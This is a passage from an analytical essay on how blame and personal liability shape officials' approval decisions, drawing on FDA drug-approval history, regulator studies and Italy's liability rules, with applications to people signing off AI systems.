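If an official who is right 80 percent of the time believes that an applicant should be refused, there is a 20 percent chance that she is wrong. If she wrongly refuses him, he complains and she is investigated. If she grants his application, she is probably wrong, but he doesn't complain, and only a spot check can catch her. With the investigation costs in Prendergast's worked example, a superior who cared only about correcting errors would investigate every complaint and check 20 percent of the grants. The official's risk of being caught in an error is then 20 percent if she refuses and 16 percent if she grants (80 percent wrong, times 20 percent checked), so she grants the application.

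The size of the penalty does not affect the official's preference, because doubling it doubles the expected penalty for both choices. This matters for personal liability because raising the penalty is the natural response to bad decisions, and in this model a higher penalty never makes her refuse honestly. She does so only if the chances of discovery change.

A superior who understands the problem will change the official's incentives in ways that look perverse. If the official is right 80 percent of the time, the best policy is to investigate only about 95 percent of complaints, although all of them are justified, and to check about 24 percent of grants. Her risk of a penalty is then 19 percent whether she grants or refuses, so she can decide honestly. If she is right only 53 percent of the time, the superior ignores about 30 percent of complaints. Below that accuracy, the superior does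 better to abandon penalties altogether, even though the official then makes no effort to find out the truth. The superior can also order her to take longer over each case, since a more certain official has less to fear from a complaint. In this model, some of a bureaucracy's delays and ignored complaints make officials less afraid to decide honestly. Prendergast (2016), in *Bureaucratic Responses*, goes further and argues that agencies that give things away for free will ignore their clients' most credible complaints.

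Prendergast offers evidence from the Los Angeles Police Department, which had been reluctant to pursue complaints against its officers until 1998, when it began to investigate all of them seriously. Complaints rose enormously. The department had suspended or fired over 10 percent of its officers since January 1998, compared with fewer than 0.05 percent per year previously, and by 2001 narcotics arrests had fallen by roughly half. Prendergast concludes that officers were giving in to suspects to avoid trouble. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one city, and some of the lost arrests may have been ones officers should never have made. The fall in arrests is stronger evidence that the threat of discipline changed officers' behaviour than that policing got worse.

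The model predicts laxity, while critics of drug regulation predict caution. Both can be right because different people complain in each case. Suspects and benefits applicants complain about refusals, whereas complaints in drug regulation mostly follow wrongful approvals. Prendergast says the model suits cases where the people harmed by a wrongful grant don't know about it or can't organise. Many AI approvals inside a company are like that. When the signer refuses a launch, the team complains to her boss, while the people the product might harm have never heard of it.

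The signer may be biased even if her job is secure and she wants to decide well. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models a utility regulator who also cares what her peers and future employers think of her ability. She should be tough and open a review to cut the company's revenue if its costs have fallen, and otherwise be generous and leave it alone. Some regulators read the evidence well and others badly, and each knows which she is. The company knows its true costs and threatens to "squawk", or publicise any tough decision that turns out to be mistaken, but it stays silent about mistakes in its favour.

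Suppose half of regulators are able and right 90 percent of the time, half are weak and right 60 percent of the time, and all start by following the evidence. Onlookers who see a correct tough decision put the chance that the regulator is able at 60 percent. After a mistaken tough decision they put it at 20 percent, and after a generous decision they learn nothing and stay at 50 percent. An able regulator who is tough can expect that estimate to average 56 percent, which is higher than if she were generous. A weak one can expect 44 percent, so she would rather be generous and avoid scrutiny.

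A weak regulator who sees evidence of falling costs can't always be generous, because if only able regulators were ever tough, toughness would prove ability and she would want to imitate it. In equilibrium, she is tough some of the time and generous the rest, and she is generous more often the more she cares about her reputation. This bias toward generosity disappears if onlookers learn the quality of every decision or of none.

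Leaver tested this with data on 99 American electric utilities in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. State commissioners serve fixed terms, and those with short terms have more reason to think about their next job. Under the model, longer terms should bring more reviews, especially when a company's costs are falling. Under the rival theory, companies buy off their regulators, which takes time and trust, so longer terms should bring fewer reviews.

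The data support the first prediction. Raising the term from five years to six was associated with a 6 percentage point higher chance of a review in a given year. The difference was 12 points for the companies whose costs had fallen most and zero for those whose costs had risen most. An extra year was also associated with household prices about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour lower, or roughly $7 a year for a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours. Leaver's figure of about $20 assumes three times as much electricity. Leaver's 2009 published version also rejects the theory that companies buy off their regulators.

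In five states that changed their commissioners' terms, the average term fell from 6.6 years to 4.8, and the share of utilities facing a new review fell from 64 percent to 5 percent. In states that kept long terms, the share fell from 57 percent to 25 percent. The extra 26-point drop in the first group is large but only weakly significant, as expected with only five states.

Leaver also considers the innocent explanation that commissioners on short terms have less time to learn the job. That alone would make reviews decline gradually after a state shortens its terms, but they dropped by about 20 points at once, while the existing commissioners still had their experience. A cleaner test would follow individual commissioners as their terms run out, which Leaver leaves for later work. The yearbooks also don't consistently record whether the commission or the company asked for each review. The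 lower prices suggest that companies weren't behind the extra reviews, since they would have requested them to raise their rates. On balance, this is decent evidence that regulators with more at stake in their reputations go easier on the party that can embarrass them. The study infers that stake from the length of a term and doesn't cover fines or lawsuits.

An AI regulator on a short contract would be in a similar position. The developer knows its system better than she does and can publicise a refusal that looks foolish. But an AI system she wrongly approves may fail in public, whereas nobody notices a utility that charges too much. If wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals both become public, Leaver's model predicts that concern for reputation won't bias her decisions. If only wrongful approvals become public, the same logic predicts too many refusals.

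### Accountability in a drug-approval experiment

Few studies compare approval decisions made with and without accountability. Tetlock and Boettger (1994) did so in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, asking subjects to judge whether a drug was acceptable for the American market. The experimenters varied the risk of side effects, the expected benefits, whether the drug was already on sale, and whether subjects felt accountable for their decisions.

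Subjects were more willing to accept a drug when its risks were lower or its benefits greater. They tolerated the least risk when they felt accountable and the drug was not yet on sale. When such a drug carried a moderate or high risk, accountable subjects were also especially likely to delay the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more lives than it would take. Accountable subjects also thought about the problem in more complex ways, so their refusals and delays didn't come from laziness.

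Tetlock and Boettger explain the result by two processes that reinforce each other. People feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, and accountable people also avoid choices that others could blame them for. Both matter most when a change would hurt people who can be identified. The private rule leads to a similar result. Withdrawing a drug that patients already take creates visible losers, so d is no longer tiny. If d rises by 10 for the official and the penalty stays at 99, her stake goes from 1 to 11 and her threshold from 1 percent to 10 percent. This suggests that an accountable signer might refuse a new AI system but renew an old one that is just as risky. The director would likewise be more tolerant of the eleven-week queue because it was there before she arrived.

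The experiment shows that accountability alone can cause refusal, delay and buck-passing, which field data can rarely establish. It doesn't show how much liability would affect a real signer. The effect could be larger or smaller, because the subjects could not lose a career or a house over an imaginary drug, and real approvers have colleagues, written procedures and years of practice. The study also tested felt accountability, which is closer to blame than to legal liability, and a lawsuit may affect people differently from having to explain themselves.

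Accountability can also push a signer towards approval. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, predicted that people who know what their audience thinks, and have not yet committed themselves, will take the easy course of adopting an acceptable position. If a chief executive has already announced the launch date, a signer accountable to him knows what he thinks, and that accountability would push her to sign.

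Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps only when it comes before the decision, the audience is one that people respect and whose views they can't guess, and they feel no pressure to justify something they have already said or done. People then criticise their own thinking and look for reasonable objections before anyone else raises them. When people are held to account for something they can't undo, they instead spend their effort on reasons why they were right.

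A sign-off regime makes the director think before she signs, but afterwards it gives her a decision to defend. If the weekly checks then turn up a few badly ranked claims, she has the strongest motive to call them a coincidence. Liability could therefore delay the system's recall as well as its approval. That delay matters because the higher threshold was safe only if the system could be recalled.

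Accountability can also make people worse at reading evidence. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, gave subjects useful information for a prediction, either alone or mixed with irrelevant details. The irrelevant details weakened everyone's use of the useful information, especially among accountable subjects, who were presumably trying to take account of everything. A thick approval file may have the same effect. A conscientious reader of the director's file could miss the important fact that 14 of the 20 badly ranked claims were handwritten, because the file also contains forty pages on the tool's purpose.

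Among working professionals, the effects of accountability depend on the job. *Do the Right Thing* found that accountability led research and account staff in advertising to give more weight to market research when they made predictions, while creative staff gave it less. Accountability also raised people's confidence in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate. A safety engineer and a product manager might therefore respond to the same liability in opposite ways, and both might feel more confident.

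Working regulators appear to share the bias that the drug experiment found. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA gives wrongful approvals far too much weight compared with wrongful refusals. The wish to avoid blame makes this worse. They also find the agency strongly averse to ambiguous risks, those whose probabilities are poorly known, and think its attitude should be the reverse. One reason to agree is that experience can resolve an uncertain risk. If a drug has a 5 percent chance of being bad and early use will reveal whether it is, the agency can withdraw it if it is bad and keep it if it is good. If each patient instead faces a well-measured 5 percent risk of harm, early use teaches the agency little. The argument depends on a regulator who is willing to withdraw what she approved, and a signer who would be penalized for admitting a mistake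 may not be.

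## What drug approval shows about caution and haste

Viscusi and Zeckhauser's complaint about the FDA is part of a debate that has gone on since the early 1970s. Drug approval is a good test of the private rule because a named official signs for each drug, and researchers can count both the drugs that arrived late and the ones that companies later withdrew.

### Who signs and what they risk

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States sends the FDA its laboratory results and trial data. A team of doctors, statisticians, chemists and other specialists reviews the application and makes a recommendation. The director of one of the agency's drug offices then normally signs the approval, according to Perrone's 2026 Associated Press report, *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*.

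The official who signs a drug approval faces very little legal risk for an honest mistake. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay by critics of the agency, notes that reviewers are immune from liability for negligence. Under a 1988 statute, if a patient sues a federal employee over negligent work, the United States replaces the employee as defendant and pays any damages. Before then, courts had given officials much the same protection for discretionary decisions.

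Even the government is hard to sue, because the law shields decisions that involve policy judgement. The Supreme Court set a limit on that protection in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a case about a baby who caught polio from an oral vaccine. The court let the family's case go ahead because they alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without test data that the rules required. The government can therefore be liable when an official skips a required step.

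Perrone presents signing as riskier, because if safety problems emerge later, investigations or lawsuits could involve individual staff as well as the agency. The two accounts are compatible, since an official can spend two years answering lawyers' questions without ever owing damages, and that prospect may be enough to deter her from signing. Prosecutors do pursue dishonesty, and in 1989 several FDA employees pleaded guilty to taking money from generic drug companies, but approving a drug in good faith doesn't carry that risk.

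An FDA signer mostly risks blame. Refusal attracts less of it than approval and can even bring honour. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer, received the application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. At the time, a new drug could go on the market after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey kept sending the file back as incomplete, which restarted the clock, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. President Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962. The private rule assumed that a signer gains nothing by refusing a bad product, but Kelsey did gain. A reward for refusing a bad drug has the same effect as a larger penalty for approving one, so it lowers the signer's risk threshold further.

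Judges made it even safer for the FDA to refuse a drug. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* quotes Vincent Kleinfeld, a Washington lawyer, who wrote in 1970 that barely one judge in a hundred would rule against the agency once it had called a product dangerous.

### The drug lag

Thalidomide also led to the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, which required companies to prove that a new drug works, not only that it is safe. The amendments ended automatic approval as well, so every new drug since then has needed someone's signature before it could be sold in the United States.

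Critics soon began to look for the drawbacks of caution. In *Introduction of New Therapeutic Drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973), the clinical pharmacologist Wardell compared the new drugs introduced in the two countries from 1962 to 1971. Nearly four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Of the drugs that reached both countries, about twice as many came to Britain first. This gap became known as the drug lag.

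Wardell's count does not distinguish valuable missing drugs from dangerous ones. From 1970, British doctors could prescribe practolol, a heart drug that the United States never approved. By the mid-1970s it had damaged the eyes and abdomens of hundreds of patients, and its maker withdrew the tablets from general use. For most of the decade that Wardell studied, Britain also did not require companies to prove that a drug worked. The lag therefore reflects differences between the two countries' laws as well as between their officials.

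Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure how the 1962 amendments affected the number of new drugs. He used data from before 1962 to estimate how that number depended on the size of the market for medicines, then projected the relationship forward. The projection implied that companies would have introduced about 40 new drugs a year without the amendments. The actual average from 1963 to 1970 was about 16, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

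The law was supposed to stop patients wasting money on drugs that did not work. Peltzman reasoned that if many older drugs were useless, doctors would have noticed, and sales of those drugs would have fallen faster than sales of drugs that had passed the new test. He found little sign of this and concluded that the law had prevented little waste. He then used the demand for new drugs to estimate what patients lost, which was the missing drugs' value to them beyond their price. He put the law's net cost at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on Americans' spending on medicines.

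Both parts of the calculation are open to challenge. The number of new drugs had been falling since about 1959, before the law changed, and it fell in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the United States with Britain. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American figure would otherwise have fallen as much as the British one, American regulation roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug. This effect is large, but much smaller than Peltzman's method implies.

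The sales test works only if doctors can spot a useless drug by prescribing it. Expert panels later helped the FDA re-examine the drugs it had admitted between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 the agency had found about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective, including many that doctors had been prescribing for years.

Peltzman's estimate has a more basic limit as evidence of how liability or blame affects a signer. Congress ordered companies to run bigger and longer trials, so even an FDA official with no fear of blame would have had to ask for them. Some of the drugs may be missing because signers were timid, but his method can't show how many.

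### The supervisor who would not sign for insulin

Henry Miller's account of human insulin gives more direct evidence of a signer's motives. In 1982 he led the FDA team reviewing Humulin, which the drug company Eli Lilly made in genetically engineered bacteria. It would be the first drug made that way. Diabetics already had insulin from pigs and cows, but the supply of animal pancreases had declined and some patients reacted badly to animal insulin.

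Lilly applied for approval of Humulin in May, and after four months the FDA's review team was ready to recommend it. The average new drug took 30.5 months. In Miller's account for the Cato Institute, he took the file to his supervisor, who answered, "Four months? No way!" and explained that if anything went wrong, people would say they had rushed it. A month later the supervisor went on holiday, and Miller took the file to the supervisor's boss, the division director, who signed it. The FDA approved Humulin in October, five months after Lilly applied.

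Miller is the only source for this story, and he has argued for lighter regulation since he left the FDA in 1994. He doesn't name the supervisor, and his accounts vary. In a version from 2000, quoted in *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, the supervisor agrees that the evidence for the drug is compelling but worries about how a quick approval would look. In the Cato version, and in a 2018 version published by the Pacific Research Institute, the supervisor fears that "we'll be toast" and expresses no view of the evidence. The difference matters because a supervisor who doubted the evidence would have had a legitimate reason to wait.

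If the 2000 version is right, the delay was pure self-protection, since the supervisor asked for no new test and could learn nothing by waiting. Patients waited only one extra month, and most had animal insulin in the meantime. Diabetes is also one of the few diseases for which Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat found the usual standard of proof too loose. I find it most telling that two officials with the same legal protection looked at the same file and decided differently.

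 The division director may have cared more about the merits, or his rank may have made him harder to blame.

One anecdote can't show how common such delays were. In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval*, Carpenter (2002) looked for the motive across many drugs and found that the FDA approved drugs faster when the patients' organisations for a disease were richer and the press covered the disease more. The private rule predicts this, because organised patients increase the blame for a wrongful refusal.

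### Deadlines and what they did to safety

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies pay fees that support drug review and the FDA commits to deciding most applications by a set date. Grail Sipes, a former FDA official, describes the current terms in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process*. The goal is ten months for a standard review and six for a priority one, counted from the day the FDA accepts the application. The fees provide over half of the drug review budget.

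A deadline makes slow reviews visible, because a company and its investors can point to a missed date. It does not oblige anyone to approve, since a refusal also meets it. The US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. The signers' legal exposure did not change over those years. The new staff may have contributed as much to the faster approvals as the deadlines did.

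It is harder to tell whether faster approval made drugs less safe. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* says that the reforms of the 1990s did not change the rate of withdrawals. But the auditor found that safety problems led companies to withdraw about 3 percent of the new drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 and about 5 percent of those approved from 1993 to 2000. Each percentage is based on a handful of withdrawals, so the difference could be due to chance.

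Approvals had bunched up in the weeks before FDA review deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) made a sharper comparison, between drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline and drugs approved at other times. The deadline group had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) and 4.4 times the odds of the FDA later adding its most serious warning to the label.

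FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that they could not reproduce the effect with the agency's own records. Carpenter and colleagues stood by their main finding. In 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, by Carpenter and three other co-authors, again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems.

The problems may be due to the difficulty of the drugs rather than the deadline, since difficult drugs may take until the deadline to review. But the comparison group included drugs approved after a missed deadline, which should be at least as difficult. The wide interval leaves the size of the effect very uncertain, but it seems more likely that some signers approved files on which they would have liked more time.

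Even so, faster review could do more good than harm. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs under the fee law saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated an upper limit of 56,000 years lost, based on the drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. The net gain would then be at least 84,000 years. But their limit leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market, and Olson (2008), in *The Risk We Bear*, linked faster reviews to more reports of serious side effects.

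Both sets of findings can be true. Faster review may have done more good than harm on average, and the approvals made just before a deadline may still have had the worst results. In that case, the remedy is to keep fast reviews but allow a short extension when a file has an open safety question.

The drug lag, at least as Wardell measured it, has since reversed. Downing, Zhang and Ross (2017), in *Regulatory Review of New Therapeutic Agents*, found that the FDA took a median of 306 days to review new medicines from 2011 to 2015, compared with 383 at the European Medicines Agency. Experts told Perrone that the FDA's reviews are now the fastest in the world.

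Critics can answer that developing a drug takes longer than reviewing it. Peter Stein, who ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs until 2025, puts development at 7 to 12 years. A cautious agency could do most of its damage during those years, through the trials it demands, and that damage would not show up in review times.

### The officials who would not sign for vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, launched a programme that promised decisions within one or two months on drugs that served national priorities, such as affordability or manufacturing in the United States. Companies received a "national priority voucher" for a particular drug, and Makary valued each voucher at more than $100 million. His principal deputy, Sara Brenner, said in the FDA's announcement that the agency could move faster "without cutting any corners on safety or scientific evaluation".

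The programme then needed someone to sign the approvals. The agency's drug director, George Tidmarsh, declined because of doubts about whether the programme was legal, according to people with direct knowledge who spoke to Perrone. Tidmarsh resigned in November 2025 over an unrelated matter. The power to sign was due to pass to Brenner, who looked further into the legal implications and also declined. It went instead to Mallika Mundkur, the deputy chief medical officer. She worked under Vinay Prasad, who led the committee of senior officials that voted on each approval, and staff reviewers had no vote.

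The legal doubts had some basis. Congress had approved the FDA's other fast routes, and agency staff had written regulations for them, whereas the voucher programme was described mostly on a web page. Sipes warned that rival companies could sue, and that judges may no longer defer to the agency as they once did, following a recent Supreme Court ruling. Dan Troy, the FDA's top lawyer under President George W. Bush, told Perrone that the law gives a commissioner broad discretion to reorganise reviews.

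Nobody has reported that Tidmarsh or Brenner objected to a particular drug. They may have feared the personal consequences of signing, or they may have believed that officials should not sign approvals they think unlawful, in which case they would have refused even without personal exposure. After they refused, a more junior official, whose own boss led the vote, signed the approvals instead. Choosing who signs can thus defeat a liability rule even when each signer takes the rule seriously.

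Officials who declined to sign may still have taken part in the decision. In a letter to Makary, the congressman Auchincloss (2026) listed eight officials, including Tidmarsh, Brenner and Mundkur, whom the press had identified as having votes on voucher approvals. A vote exposes an official much less than a signature does. If eight people split the cautious official's penalty of 99 from the earlier example, but each still gets the full credit of 1, her threshold rises from 1 percent to about 7.5 percent. If they split the credit as well, it stays at 1 percent.

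The written rules describe a different arrangement. Under the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Review Council* (2026), which took effect three days before Perrone's report, the council only advises. Reviewers first present their own recommendation, the council votes by simple majority, and the director of the relevant centre then makes a final recommendation and must explain it in writing. The commissioner chairs the council but has no vote on whether a drug is fit for approval. The deputy chief medical officer signs the letter that grants a voucher, but the rules do not specify who signs the drug's approval.

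Reviewers lower in the agency also felt the pressure. Eli Lilly wanted a quick decision on its weight-loss pill and asked the FDA to spend one week, instead of the standard 60 days, checking the application for missing information. They settled on two weeks. One person involved told Perrone that when reviewers raised gaps in the application, a senior official said they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. The official's reported response is uncomfortably close to the conduct alleged in *Berkovitz*.

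The fast track still produced delays and refusals. In January 2026 Reuters reported that reviewers had delayed decisions on two drugs. They questioned the trial data and the risk of abuse for bitopertin, a drug for a rare disorder that makes patients extremely sensitive to sunlight. They were also looking into side effects, including a death, for the diabetes drug Tzield. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the delays a very good sign.

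The FDA rejected bitopertin in February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rare Malady Drug Goes From FDA Priority to Reject in Four Months* (2026). BioSpace's *Disc's FDA Rejection Raises Questions About Commissioner's Vouchers* noted that the decision rested on information the agency already had when it awarded the voucher.

With Tzield, by contrast, reviewers reportedly favoured approval for children who had recently developed diabetes, while Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting drug director, thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Its maker, Sanofi, reportedly asked to leave the programme, according to BioSpace's *Sanofi wins type 1 diabetes nod for Tzield*. Høeg lost her job in May, and the FDA (2026) approved the new use on 12 June, almost seven months after the original target date.

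Her successor, Michael Davis, wrote in a memo about the episode that she repeatedly overruled career scientists and failed to document her evidence, according to BioCentury's *Memo details Høeg's role in blocking Tzield approval* (2026). A successor's memo is not a neutral source, and a death among treated patients is a serious reason to hesitate. But the case counts against the idea that senior political officials always lean towards approval.

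Makary left in May 2026, and the review council had disbanded by June, as Eglovitch (2026), in *DIA*, reported from an industry conference. In November, Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme, but the health department says that it is still running and that officials are refining it. The FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual, according to McGovern (2026) in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*. Five of the approvals came after Makary left. pharmaphorum's *Are Makary's priority review vouchers about to be canned?* (2026) says there were none after he left, but McGovern names two. Career scientists are again overseeing the timetable for the nine remaining drugs.

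Supporters see the programme as overdue change at a slow agency. Makary defended it by saying that the FDA had to try new things, according to Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026). Kate Rawson, an industry analyst whom Eglovitch quotes, credited it with removing "administrative dead space" between the end of a trial and the application. But Stein, at the same conference, called the two-month timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers".

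In *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative* (Kuntz, 2026), Lynch called the programme "the worst of both worlds" because it risked political influence even though many of the drugs might have qualified for another fast route. The consumer group CSPI (2026) noted that companies with White House pricing deals market 10 of the 22 drugs. A signer in that position has a superior who badly wants approval, so she may have a far larger stake in granting it than an ordinary reviewer.

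The safety record can't settle the dispute yet. If companies normally withdraw about 5 percent of new drugs and the rushed reviews tripled that rate, there would still be a one-in-seven chance that none of 12 approved drugs would ever be withdrawn.

Gardner (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*, that Brenner will run the agency again, so declining to sign evidently did not end her career.

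### Fear without liability

FDA signers have been close to immune from personal liability for honest mistakes throughout this history. Congress changed the proof required for approval in 1962 and the agency's funding and review deadlines in 1992, and patients' groups grew stronger, but no reform changed what an individual signer could owe. The record therefore can't show how much more cautious signers would become if their liability increased.

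Signers can still fear criticism when they are protected from liability. Miller's supervisor, if the story is true, had almost nothing to lose in court and still would not sign because he was thinking about what people would say. Tetlock and Boettger's subjects, who faced no lawsuit either, also grew more cautious when they felt accountable. Designers of an AI approval process who indemnify signers against damages should expect them to keep worrying about hearings and headlines.

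The voucher case is the exception in which named officials had legal worries, and it rests on anonymous accounts of two people's reasons. It is better evidence of who signs when others refuse than of how cautious liability makes officials. To measure liability's effect on caution, researchers need to compare officials who can be fined, sued or prosecuted for what they sign with the same kind of official who can't.

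## What happens when officials can be punished for a signature

FDA officials feared criticism even though they were almost never liable for honest mistakes. Italy is a better test of liability because its officials can owe the state large sums for decisions they signed, and researchers have tried to measure how much this slows them down. But fear of blame would make Italian officials cautious even without the law, so it helps to look first at how officials behave when they mostly face blame rather than liability.

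### Why officials prefer the defensible choice

Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians try harder to escape blame for losses than to win credit for gains, because voters react more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size. A minister who closes one clinic and opens a better one may therefore lose support overall. The theory also explains why politicians sometimes give up power. When the US Congress tied public pensions to prices in 1972, its members lost the chance to claim credit for each increase but no longer risked blame for refusing one.

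Hood (2011), in *The Blame Game*, applied the idea to officials as well as politicians and sorted their methods of avoiding blame into three kinds. They can manage the story, for example by releasing bad figures on a busy news day. They can move the responsibility to a contractor, a committee or a junior colleague. Or they can choose the policy that is easiest to defend, such as following a standard procedure to the letter, copying other agencies, or withdrawing a service altogether.

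If the director of claims only changes how she presents her decision about the ranking tool, she makes the same decision and explains it better. If she moves responsibility to someone else, a different person signs, as happened with the FDA's voucher approvals. If she chooses the policy that is easiest to defend, she may approve something different. She might order the four-month test because nobody could criticise her for it, or buy a worse tool because three other agencies already use it. Blame avoidance can therefore lead to a wrongful approval as easily as a wrongful refusal.

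Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C.Y.A.*, asked 950 managers in a large German public body how often they made defensive decisions, meaning that they believed one option was best for the organisation but chose another to protect themselves. According to the summary in Battini and Decarolis (2019), *L'amministrazione si difende*, managers described about a quarter of their ten most important decisions in the previous year as defensive. Eighty percent had made at least one such decision, and 17 percent said at least half of theirs were defensive. Defensive decisions were most common where teams responded to failure by looking for someone to blame.

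Managers may under-report defensive decisions out of embarrassment, or over-report them because "I had to protect myself" is a good excuse for a choice that turned out badly. The survey mostly measures blame. According to *Burocrazia difensiva*, by Battaglia, Battini and colleagues, authorities outside Italy generally pay for their officials' mistakes and rarely recover the money from them.

### Italy's claims against its own officials

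An Italian official who causes a loss to the public purse through intent or gross negligence may have to repay it personally. Prosecutors attached to the Court of Auditors, which oversees public spending and tries these cases, decide whether to sue, rather than the agency that lost the money. The judges can reduce the sum, but the official can't know in advance whether they will. Since 2008 public bodies have been forbidden to insure their officials against this liability. The administrator who takes out such a policy and the official it covers must each personally pay the public purse ten times the premiums. Officials may still buy insurance with their own money.

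Officials can also become liable through other people's lawsuits. If an official awards a building contract unlawfully and a losing bidder wins damages, prosecutors can try to recover the money from the official. Battini and Decarolis describe how this delayed flood protection works on the Bisagno, a torrent that runs through Genoa. A losing bidder challenged the award, but the administrative court refused to suspend the works because the public interest in building them came first. The special commissioner in charge stopped them anyway, because he might have had to pay the bidder's compensation himself if the final judgment went against the award. The delay lasted about three years.

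Italians call officials' fear of signing the *paura della firma*. The most famous claims against officials made it worse. Prosecutors sought €3.9 billion from former ministers and senior officials over derivatives contracts that the Treasury had signed. Their claim against Maria Cannata, who ran the public debt office, was almost €1 billion. In June 2018 the court ruled that it had no jurisdiction, and the prosecutors appealed. No official could pay such a sum, but a claim that large can still affect what other officials think might happen if they sign.

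The court's ordinary caseload also grew, from between 1,200 and 1,500 first-instance judgments a year in 2005–2011 to between 2,000 and 2,300 in 2012–2017. Battaglia and colleagues found that about 60 percent of judgments in public contract cases went against the official. In a sample of about 70 judgments on public contracts, the first ruling came an average of 13 years after the contract. The state collects only about 12 percent of what the court awards, largely because uninsured officials can't pay.

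### Insurance prices and late tenders

Battini and Decarolis looked for evidence that officials fear punishment in two kinds of data. One was a set of 39,568 insurance quotes, which they collected from a comparison website in April 2018 and which covered 65 kinds of job in nine kinds of public body. The median premium was about €300 a year. Raising the cover twentyfold, from €250,000 to €5 million, about doubled the premium, from a little under €200 to almost €400. Officials have to pay for this insurance themselves, and Battini and Decarolis take the existence of the market as proof that officials feel at risk.

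The prices also suggest that the risk of having to pay is small. An insurer that charges €300 expects to pay out less than that on average for the losses it covers. If officials are very afraid, the average sum they would owe is a less plausible reason than years of hearings or a stalled career, which insurers can't cover, or legal fees, which some policies leave out. The data are quotes and don't show how many officials bought a policy or which ones.

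By 2020 the number of quotes had reached 133,781 and the highest premium was €1,100. Battaglia and colleagues interpret the higher maximum premiums and a sharp fall in the number of policies offering €5 million of cover as signs that insurers saw more risk. The rise in the number of quotes is weaker evidence, because each quote is a combination of a job and a type of policy, and adding combinations raises the total even if customers are no more afraid.

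In the other test, Battini and Decarolis measured the gap between the end of a building project's design and the start of its tender. An official afraid to sign can lengthen this gap by doing nothing or by asking for opinions that aren't required. They had dates for 16,537 projects, about a fifth of those in the government's database, and the average gap was three times as long as planned. They then checked whether the overrun was larger where and when the regional sections of the Court of Auditors issued more judgments on public contracts.

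A building boom could increase both judgments and delays, so simply comparing the two would mislead. The study instead used changes in the number of administrative staff at each regional section from 2012 to 2017, because more staff let a section issue more judgments but should not affect building projects directly. By this estimate, one extra judgment increased the overrun by about 1 percent.

If a gap planned for 100 days lasts 300, 1 percent of the 200-day overrun is two days. The court issued 160 to 190 judgments a year on public contracts, or eight or nine for the average regional section. At two days per extra judgment, doubling an average section's output would add two to three weeks to an overrun of more than six months.

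The method would fail if the court sent staff to regions where contracts were already in trouble, because delays would then be causing the judgments. It may also understate the fear, because it detects only how officials respond to extra judgments in their own region, and officials everywhere had read about the €3.9 billion claim. Insurers charged the same premiums in every region, which fits a national fear. Either way, the best direct estimate of how much personal liability slows Italian officials is modest, and far from the paralysis that politicians describe.

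Officials' own answers show a similar gap between talk and behaviour. In Battini and Decarolis (2020), *Indagine sull'amministrazione difensiva*, 538 officials responsible for public contracts chose what they would do in four situations before answering questions about defensive behaviour. In one situation, which closely resembled the Bisagno case, they could wait for the final ruling on a challenged award or go ahead. In that situation and two others, between 75 and 87 percent chose to act. In the fourth, however, about 80 percent said they would ask the national anti-corruption authority for an opinion that the law didn't require. Yet the same officials estimated that between 30 and 50 percent of decisions, their own and their colleagues', were defensive.

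Respondents may have recognised which answer to the situations was admirable and given it. But requesting an unnecessary opinion is also the easiest defensive behaviour to admit to, because it looks conscientious.

### Easier to act, riskier to wait

In July 2020, during the pandemic, the Italian government tried to reverse the incentive. For a limited period, officials who caused a loss by acting would be liable only if they intended it, while those who caused a loss by failing to act would still be liable for gross negligence. This moved the private threshold towards signing, because it reduced the penalty for a failed approval and kept the penalty for a harmful refusal to decide. The government first set the rule to expire at the end of 2021, then repeatedly extended it. Amante's *Extension until 31 December* covers the final vote on the last extension, which ran to the end of 2025.

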